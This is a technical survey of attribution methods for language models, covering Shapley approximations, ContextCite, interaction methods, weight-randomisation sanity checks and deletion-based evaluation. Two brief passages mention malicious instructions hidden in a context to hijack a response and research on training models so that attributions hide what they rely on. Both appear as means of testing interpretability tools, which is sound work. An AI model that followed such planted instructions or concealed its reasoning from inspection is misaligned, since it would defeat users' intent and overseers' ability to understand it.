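Computing exact values for $n$ parts takes $2^n$ model runs, because the formula uses $v(S)$ for every subset of parts and each subset is a different prompt. That is 1,024 runs for 10 parts, about a million for 20 and about $10^{30}$ for 100. No subset can be skipped safely, because the model might behave differently on that one.

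One way to approximate the values is to sample random orders. Halving the typical error then takes about four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which instead fits $g$ to a sample of subsets by linear regression. A subset of $k$ parts gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

With ten parts, a prompt that keeps one part gets 70 times the weight of a prompt that keeps five. The empty and full prompts have infinite weight, so $g$ has to match the model exactly on both. If the regression uses all $2^n$ subsets, it returns the exact Shapley values.

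Scoring large parts of the prompt takes fewer model runs than scoring small ones. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents that a search system added to the prompt, separately for each token of the answer. For $n$ documents, it allows $10n$ runs, or all $2^n$ combinations of documents if that is fewer, so ten documents take 100 runs.

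### What it means to remove a word

These methods also require a choice of baseline. They can delete a part of the prompt, mask it, or resample it by filling the gap with material from other texts. Masking is a problem because, as already mentioned, most text-generating models rarely saw such gaps in training. Deleting "never" from the film review leaves "Her acting fails to impress", which is fluent but says the opposite, so the score measures the effect of reversing the meaning. Resampling words separately can produce nonsense such as "the capital of the spoon containing Dallas". This affects SHAP more than leave-one-out, because many of SHAP's prompts lack half of their words or more. Removing whole sentences does less damage, though it can still leave an "it" that refers to nothing.

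Resampling also needs a rule for choosing replacements. Lundberg and Lee defined $v(S)$ as the model's average output over inputs that share the parts in $S$, so the replacements have to fit those parts. Researchers call this conditional SHAP. Because this average is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee suggested drawing the missing parts independently of the parts in $S$, which amounts to interventional SHAP.

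*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows the difference with a model that ignores one of its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two agree 90% of the time, and both are 1 in the case being explained. Interventional SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 0, because changing it never changes the output. Under conditional SHAP, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9 if $x_1$ is unknown, but adds nothing if $x_1$ is already known. Conditional SHAP averages these contributions of 0.4 and 0, so $x_2$ gets 0.2 and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.3.

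Researchers disagree about whether that 0.2 is a mistake. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that Merrick and Taly found it paradoxical to credit an input the model ignores, while Adler and colleagues welcomed a method that detects indirect influence. The paper finds serious problems with both versions, because conditional SHAP requires another model of how the inputs are related and interventional SHAP tests the model on inputs outside its normal range. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right version depends on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses the example of someone studying which genes relate to a blood cancer, who may prefer conditional scores because the patient's biology matters more there than the model.

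Interventional SHAP is better suited to explaining why a language model produced a particular output, because a word that the model does not use should score zero. Its drawback is that it creates odd prompts. Conditional SHAP would also need a second language model to fill the gaps, and that model could put the removed word back. For example, if "Dallas" were removed from a prompt that later mentioned the Cowboys, the second model would probably fill the gap with "Dallas" again, and "Dallas" would lose part of its credit to "Cowboys".

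### From one token to a whole answer

For a whole generated answer, these methods usually measure the log-probability of the original answer after each altered prompt. This takes one run per prompt, because the model processes the existing answer's tokens instead of generating new ones. But the score depends on the answer's exact wording. If the model would have given the same fact in other words without sentence A, the log-probability still falls, and A gets credit for the phrasing.

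Without token probabilities, these methods have to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and compare it with the original. *llmSHAP* (2025) analyses a problem that random sampling then causes. The same subset appears several times in the Shapley calculation, sometimes as the prompt with a part and sometimes as the prompt without another part. If the model gives a different answer each time, the terms no longer cancel and the scores don't add up to the total. Storing one answer per subset and reusing it restores the axioms and saves runs, but makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the noise, but the scores still don't add up exactly if each use of a subset draws new answers.

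*MaxShapley* (2025), designed for search engines that write answers from several sources, avoids rerunning the model that wrote the answer. It splits the answer into key points and uses a language model to score how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the sum, over the points, of the best support that any source in the set provides. Exact Shapley values for this kind of function take little computation, and the method needs at most $nm$ calls to the scoring model for $n$ sources and $m$ points.

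But *MaxShapley* measures which sources support a statement, not which sources caused the model to make it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it, so *MaxShapley* would miss it.

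### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built ContextCite to find the causes. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into $d$ sentences.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of $d$ zeros and ones, and delete the sentences marked zero.
3. Compute the probability $p$ of the original response after this shortened context, and convert it to $y = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better.
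4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 32 to 256 random lists.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $y$ from $v$, and use its weights as the scores.

The fit in the last step uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_j \big(y_j - b - w \cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

With the penalty, ContextCite can score more sentences than it has runs. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, about a third of the runs that leave-one-out needs. This works when only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually the case in summarisation and question answering, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the response's probability at least twofold. To explain a single statement in a long response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the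 text before it.

Researchers can check the scores by hiding a malicious instruction in the context, because they then know the cause of the response in advance. When such an instruction took control of the response, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

Like Shapley values, a linear model's scores don't distinguish the two cases with A and B. If we fit a linear model to the four rows of the table above, without the penalty or the conversion in step 3, A and B get ½ each in both cases. The fit is off by ¼ on every row, and the errors have opposite signs in the two cases, but the scores don't show this difference.

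Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text of their documents, using 128 altered contexts, and found that it split credit among copies of a fact. When a fact was repeated, the passage that annotators had marked received about a third of the score that marked passages received when a fact appeared only once, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13. All the copies together received about as much as a single unrepeated passage. A reader who looks only at the top few sources could therefore miss a fact that decided the answer.

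### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a given response, which many commercial services do not provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) proposed a method that needs only text. They collect prompts and responses from the model and train a second network, the energy-based surrogate, to give low values (energies) to pairs of prompt and response that belong together. For contrast, they also train it on responses from people and other models, and on mismatched fragments of prompts and responses.

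They then train a third network, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen sentence of the response. Training rewards low energy between the response sentence and the selected prompt sentences, and high energy between the response sentence and the unselected ones. A penalty keeps the selection small. The interpreter can then explain new outputs without calling the original model again.

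Collecting the surrogate's training data takes 20,000 calls. The researchers compared the surrogate with a text-only version of LIME, which takes 1,000 calls for a typical prompt of 15 sentences, so the surrogate requires fewer calls in total after 20 prompts. To measure faithfulness, they ran the original model on the selected prompt sentences alone and again on the prompt without them. Each time, they measured how much of the output sentence being explained survived, meaning that the new text implied it, that the new text contained a similar sentence, or that the old sentence was still probable. They then subtracted the second result from the first, so a larger gap indicates a more faithful explanation. The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote short biographies from lists of facts.

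| Method | Implied | Similar | Probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in prompt and response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own rating of the sentences | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The surrogate does better than random selection but worse than LIME on all three measures, and the same held for Gemma-2-9B. It beats plain word matching only on the first measure, which Rezaee and colleagues consider the most reliable because it does not depend on wording. Gemma's own ratings also beat the surrogate on that measure, scoring 0.289 against 0.228. The surrogate therefore saves calls but is less accurate than LIME, and each surrogate covers only one model and one kind of task.

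LIME and ContextCite compute their scores by testing the model on variations of the prompt in question. The trained interpreter instead infers from earlier outputs which sentences usually matter, so it can't detect when one of those sentences had no effect on the current output.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

Scoring interactions takes much more computation than scoring single words, because a prompt of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) computes separate scores for words that work only together and words that can replace each other. It runs the model on every subset of the words it scores, so it selects just 10 words from each prompt. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier interaction methods handled no more than about 20 parts.

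Their own method, SPEX, handles about 1,000. It writes the target as a sum with one term for every group of parts:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ measures the effect of group $T$. It is added to the sum when an even number of the group's parts are present and subtracted when the number is odd. For the pair A and B, $F$ is ¼ when the model needs both and −¼ when one is enough, which is the amount by which the linear fit was off. SPEX relies on nearly all coefficients being close to zero. It chooses which parts to mask using an error-correcting code, which normally lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal, and decodes the model's outputs to find the few large coefficients.

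For 100 parts, this still takes about 20,000 runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a group of parts has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX therefore runs the model on randomly masked prompts, trains a set of trees to predict the target, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. It predicted the model's output on new masked inputs about 15–25% better than a LASSO fit without interactions, which also stopped improving as the researchers added runs.

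The trees only approximate the model, so coefficients that are exact for the trees can be wrong for the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which calculates interactions from the trees much faster and can add an estimate of what the trees missed. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and other methods across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. The correction becomes noisier as prompts get longer and groups get larger, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. Their comparison with exact values for text was also limited to inputs of up to 25 parts, because computing those values by brute force was not feasible for longer ones.

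On long prompts, researchers have to judge interactions by other means. Kang and colleagues compared the interactions SPEX found with the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering questions from several Wikipedia articles, and the two largely agreed. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators only listed the sentences. Their list can show that SPEX found the right sentences, but not whether the model needed them together or could have used one in place of another.

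## Can an attribution ignore the model it is meant to explain?

A method that highlighted "Dallas" and "capital" whatever the model had learned would please human annotators, but its scores would not depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain tested for this in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) by randomizing the weights of image classifiers and computing the attributions again. The new explanations were much like those for the trained classifiers. They expanded the work in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (NIPS 2018), whose tests became widely used.

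### Scrambling the weights

The weight-randomisation test begins with a trained network and an attribution for one image. The researcher replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the attribution for the same class, and compares the new map with the original. They then randomise the layer below as well and compare again, continuing down to the input until no learned weights remain. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as trained.

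The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues randomised it in 17 steps. They also tested two smaller networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

They used four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, SSIM (structural similarity index), compares two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in them. As a check, the researchers compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

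The tests covered plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and several methods designed for images. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heat map by the Guided Backprop map.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed drastically once the output layer was random. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Its Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything about bones.

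The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The object was still visible in their maps after scrambling, and the measures that ignored signs stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately, so different pixels now counted for the class, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

The evidence on Guided Grad-CAM is a little weaker than the rest. A NIPS reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted paper looked identical to the Guided Backprop maps, even where Grad-CAM was zero and the product of the two should have been zero.

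### Shuffled labels and edge detectors

In the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Some methods gave similar maps for both networks, which suggests that those methods cannot show how a network has learned to relate images to labels.

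A second NIPS reviewer was not fully convinced by this argument. The parts of a picture that help a network recognise it may also help the network memorise it, in which case similar maps would be correct. Weight randomisation is easier to interpret because a network with random weights has not memorised anything.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Its output looked strikingly like several of the saliency maps. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", so a person who expects an explanation is likely to accept it.

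A network with a single convolutional layer shows how edges can get into a gradient. Suppose the network slides a filter $w$ of 3 × 3 weights over an image $x$, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

Here $(w*x)_{ij}$ is the filter's result at position $(i,j)$, and $a$ is 1 where that result is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine results around it are positive. In a patch of even brightness all nine have the same sign, so all the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the signs differ and the gradient changes. This happens with random filter weights as well as trained ones.

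The second reviewer replied that a network like this is an edge detector followed by a sum, so a map of edges may be the correct explanation. The objection is fair, and trained networks use edges too. The comparison with edge detectors shows how easily a map can look meaningful, but the evidence that some maps ignore the model comes from the randomisation tests.

### Why a map can survive scrambling

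One reason is multiplication by the input. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of zero in any network, because the pixel doesn't differ from the baseline. About 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. In a note about the first version of the study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed that shared zeros can greatly raise the correlation between two attributions. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions is set to zero.

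When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the maps of the trained and scrambled networks fell to about 0.4. They got almost the same correlation, 0.42, when they multiplied one image by two unrelated lists of random numbers and compared the results. The remaining similarity therefore came from the image. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation between the networks' maps fell to zero.

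Both men helped invent integrated gradients. They state that the test did not show the method to be untrustworthy, but that they have not shown it to be trustworthy either. Their correction applies to the scores, but someone who looks at a heat map that omits the scores' signs still sees the digit, whether or not the network was trained.

An attribution can also ignore the model when the method replaces the gradient with its own rules for the backward pass. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight such methods, including Guided Backprop and LRP. All except DeepLIFT produced maps that did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

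Many of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries. Take an invented network with three identical layers, and start the backward pass from two different classes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}14\\13\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}^3\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}13\\14\end{pmatrix}$$

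The two starting points have nothing in common, but after three layers the scores are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches the form $c\,\gamma^{\top}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed lists of numbers. Multiplying this by any starting scores $v$ gives $(\gamma \cdot v)\,c$, so the starting scores change only the scale of the map $c$. Software that rescales the map for display removes that difference too. The map therefore loses the influence of the last layers, which determine the class the network chooses.

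This failure also occurs in trained networks. For a picture of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel", so the maps can't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its rules let positive and negative contributions affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT had the same problem. AttnLRP also keeps negative contributions, so the theorem does not cover it.

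Deletion methods depend more directly on the model, because they compute their scores from its outputs. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP gave completely uniform maps for a fully scrambled image network, whose output no longer depended on which parts of the picture were present.

### From images to words

Embeddings have no outlines that could show through in an attribution, so the results for images may not carry over to text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They scrambled the model from the top layer down, ten times for each layer, and measured the cosine similarity between the attribution scores before and after scrambling, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

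For integrated gradients, the median similarity was close to zero once the top layer was randomized, with or without multiplication by the input. But in the image network Inception, maps with the multiplication kept about twice as much similarity as maps without it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that saliency methods respond more to a model's weights for text than for images. They recommend computing the scores both with and without the multiplication to see how much of the pattern comes from the input. Their text result is based on about ten sentences and one model.

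A larger study from the same year suggests the opposite. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested four models, including BERT, on four datasets. They scrambled only the classification head, the small set of layers that turns the model's internal representation into a label. For each text, they compared the highest-scoring quarter of tokens before and after scrambling, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. Two randomly chosen sets would overlap by about 14% on this measure. For comparison, they also trained each model twice, starting from different random heads, and the two versions gave the same label to the vast majority of texts.

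| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between trained and scrambled head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Gradient-norm attributions for a trained model were as similar to those for a model with a random head as to those for a second model trained the same way. Only KernelSHAP showed a clear difference between the two comparisons.

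The studies may disagree partly because the researchers scrambled different parts of the model, since Zafar and colleagues left everything below the head intact. But in the BERT test by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, the scores changed even when only the top layer was random, so this cannot be the whole reason. A likelier reason is how the studies handled signs. Zafar and colleagues reduced each token's gradients to a norm, which is never negative. A random head can turn "fantastic" from evidence for a positive review into evidence against it, while leaving it the word with the strongest effect. That change lowers the cosine similarity between signed scores but doesn't affect the word's rank by norm.

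*Double Trouble* (2021) found evidence that fits this reading when it tested a deletion method that replaces each word with alternatives suggested by BERT. After the researchers randomised the classifier, the score changed sign for 62% of tokens in film reviews and 50% in a dataset of sentence pairs, roughly as expected if the old and new signs were unrelated. The size of the scored parts also matters. In 10 of 12 comparisons in *More Than Words* (2021), the top-scoring sentences overlapped less between trained and untrained models than the top-scoring tokens did.

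Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that, even with a scrambled head, removing the highest-scoring tokens changed the prediction sooner than removing random ones. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a scrambled head still computes some function of the text, and a faithful method should find the words that function depends on.

All of these text experiments used classifiers. Few researchers, if any, have published weight-randomisation tests of attributions for current models that generate text. Recent evaluations tend to alter the prompt rather than the model, as Huang and Chan did with Llama and Mistral models of up to 70 billion parameters. The closest evidence concerns features rather than attributions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated ratings of feature interpretability were similar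 for trained and randomised language models.

The test would be simple to run on the Dallas prompt. One would keep the logit of "Austin" as the target, scramble the weights one layer after another, and recompute the scores. If "Dallas" and "capital" still had the highest scores, the method would be responding to something about the words other than what the model knows about Texas. A little similarity between the original and recomputed scores would not be a concern, because the residual stream carries the embedding of the last word, "is", directly to the output even in an untrained model.

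### Objections to the tests

A method can pass the weight-randomisation test by producing noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, point to a factor in the formula for SSIM, which for two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, and in this test that is an ideal result. A program that gave every pixel a random score, without using the model at all, would get top marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so their good results may owe something to this.

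Binder and colleagues then ranked the methods by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measuring how the prediction changed. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. Binder and several of his co-authors helped invent LRP, so they have a stake in this result. They also admit that blurring creates unnatural images, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on this experiment.

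They also object that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the upper layers being scrambled. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel whatever $g$ does, so a faithful attribution should give it zero both before and after scrambling. Features that are strongly active in $\phi$ also tend to dominate the output under random upper weights. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the logits stayed correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also stay similar. Transformers have skip connections too, which form the residual stream.

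These points explain why moderate similarity is not a failure when the lower layers are intact, but they do not explain why the map for the bone X-rays looked the same even when every weight was random.

The choice of task can also determine whether a method passes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an MNIST image contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well highlight it too, so a good method could fail the check.

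They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one task, each picture paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its Guided Backprop maps again differed clearly from those of a random network.

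Yona and Greenfeld thus showed that Guided Backprop does not completely ignore the model, but they tested only two methods and judged the maps largely by eye. Success on these tasks also does not help someone with an ordinary photograph of one object, for which a trained and an untrained network can still give the same map.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image transformer that produces its own explanation maps. After the researchers scrambled its weights, the top tenth of image patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Yet the cosine similarity between the maps was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the maps ignored the weights. It was high because the maps were smooth and positive everywhere, and any two maps like that have a high cosine similarity.

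### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two changes to the weight-randomisation test. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages each attribution over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps, to reduce noise. Gradient methods then scored worse, because much of the apparent change in their maps had been noise, while Guided Backprop scored about the same as before. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

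The second, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare maps with each other at all. It scrambles the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the attribution becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the original attribution, $\hat{e}$ is the attribution after scrambling, and $p_b$ is the share of scores that fall into bin $b$ of a histogram. A faithful method should give a positive result, since a random network has no orderly behaviour to explain. A method that always produces noise scores low because the formula accounts for disorder in the original attribution. Randomising the whole network at once also avoids the problem of intact lower layers.

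The new test ranked Guided Backprop above the plain gradient methods, contrary to the original finding. No method scored best on every network and dataset, and a few sometimes scored slightly below random attributions, so the ranking deserves little trust. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones changed them. The highest score was 0.74. In all 16 settings, at least one revised test scored higher than the original, though often by less than the margin of error.

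Every method Binder and colleagues tried gave attributions that changed to some degree when the weights did, so all of them passed the test in the weakest sense. They recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights have any effect, and not for ranking the methods that pass.

A method that fails a randomisation test under a suitable measure cannot answer questions about the model, because it would have given the same explanation if the model had learned nothing. But Sarpong and Commey call both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A method that adds noise to an otherwise fixed map would pass while revealing nothing about the model's reasons. Random weights also don't represent a model that someone has altered to deceive. Zafar and colleagues cite research on such deception, including training models so that attributions hide what they rely on.

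## How accurate are word and sentence attributions on current language models?

Attributions can depend on a model's weights and still point to the wrong words. For an ordinary prompt, nobody knows which words the model relied on, so researchers can't measure accuracy directly. Instead, they check the scores against something they can observe, such as how the output changes when they remove the highest-scoring text.

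### Deletion curves

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes parts of the prompt one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability of the original answer after each step. If the scores are accurate, the probability should fall early.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and supplies four sentences. A says that Dallas is in Texas, B says that Austin is the capital of Texas, and C and D are about the weather. One attribution method ranks the sentences B, A, C, D and another ranks them C, B, D, A. With invented probabilities for "Austin", the two curves are:

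| Sentences removed | Ranking B, A, C, D | Ranking C, B, D, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.30 for the first ranking and 0.50 for the second, so the first is better. An insertion curve instead starts from an empty prompt and adds the highest-scoring parts first, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early.

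Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use one point instead of a whole curve. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top-scoring parts are removed. Removing only the top sentence gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for the first ranking and 0.1 for the second. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top-scoring parts remain, so lower is better. If B alone gives "Austin" a probability of 0.6 and C alone gives it 0.1, sufficiency is 0.3 for the first ranking and 0.8 for the second. The two measures can conflict if another sentence repeats B, because removing B then changes little even though B alone still supports the answer.

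Deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion. Huang and Chan point this out for Value Zeroing, which sets each token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. In theory, it should score highest whenever the test measures changes in probability.

Whether an attribution method beats a random order can also depend on whether the test deletes or inserts tokens. Huang and Chan removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often a model's classification changed. For Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, integrated gradients scored 0.169 on deletion, slightly worse than the 0.177 for a random order (higher is better). On insertion, where lower is better, they scored 0.128, clearly better than the 0.172 for a random order. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

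Planted clues avoid this ambiguity because the researcher knows the correct attribution. Bastings and colleagues added made-up tokens to training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in contexts. But a planted clue is usually one strong cause, and a method that finds it may still do badly when an output depends on many weak ones.

### Damaged prompts

Another problem with deletion tests is that models are rarely trained on text with gaps. Removing words may lower the probability of the answer by breaking the text, even if those words held no evidence. The problem grows as the test removes more text, so later points on a deletion curve are less informative about how the model handled the intact prompt.

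Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid blanks altogether. They compare the probability of the response $r$ to the prompt $p$ with its average probability over all the tokens that could have stood in position $i$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(w \mid p_{\setminus i})\; P(r \mid p_{i \to w})}$$

Here $p_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in position $i$, and $P(w \mid p_{\setminus i})$ is the model's probability of $w$ in that position given the text on both sides. A language model normally predicts from left to right, so this probability is computed with Bayes' rule from how likely $w$ is after the earlier text and how likely the later text is after $w$.

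Suppose the model assigns "Dallas" a probability of 0.2, "Houston" 0.2 and "Oakland" 0.6, and answers "Austin" with probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 respectively. The weighted average is 0.39, so "Dallas" scores $\log(0.9/0.39) \approx 0.84$. All three prompts are normal English, but the score shares a weakness of conditional SHAP. If another word, such as "Cowboys", already makes "Dallas" predictable, the score is close to zero even if the model relied on "Dallas". The sum also has a term for every token in the vocabulary, so calculating it in full takes a lot of compute. Shilpika and colleagues evaluated eight models, but on only seven prompts, which is too few to establish how the method compares with others.

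### Keeping the amount of text equal

Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler kind of deletion test in 2024. It treats each token's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. Their Soft-NS measure, a version of sufficiency, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Soft-NC, a version of comprehensiveness, removes it with that probability. In both cases the embedding of a removed token becomes a list of zeros. The test then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the Hellinger distance:

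$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2}$$

This is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 if they have no overlap. If $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

and higher is better for both.

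In January 2026, Huang and Chan showed that these measures reward methods for giving high scores in general. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for plain gradients, integrated gradients and similar methods, and 8 for Value Zeroing. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than every real method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words and got 0.138. The other methods got between 0.032 and 0.089.

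Their corrected measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, first make every method's scores have the same average, $\pi$. They do this by raising each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 tokens on average. With $\alpha = ½$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 tokens. The order of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve. The table gives the averages over five datasets, three for classification and two for longer text.

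| Method | Llama, π-Soft-NS | Llama, π-Soft-NC | Mistral, π-Soft-NS | Mistral, π-Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
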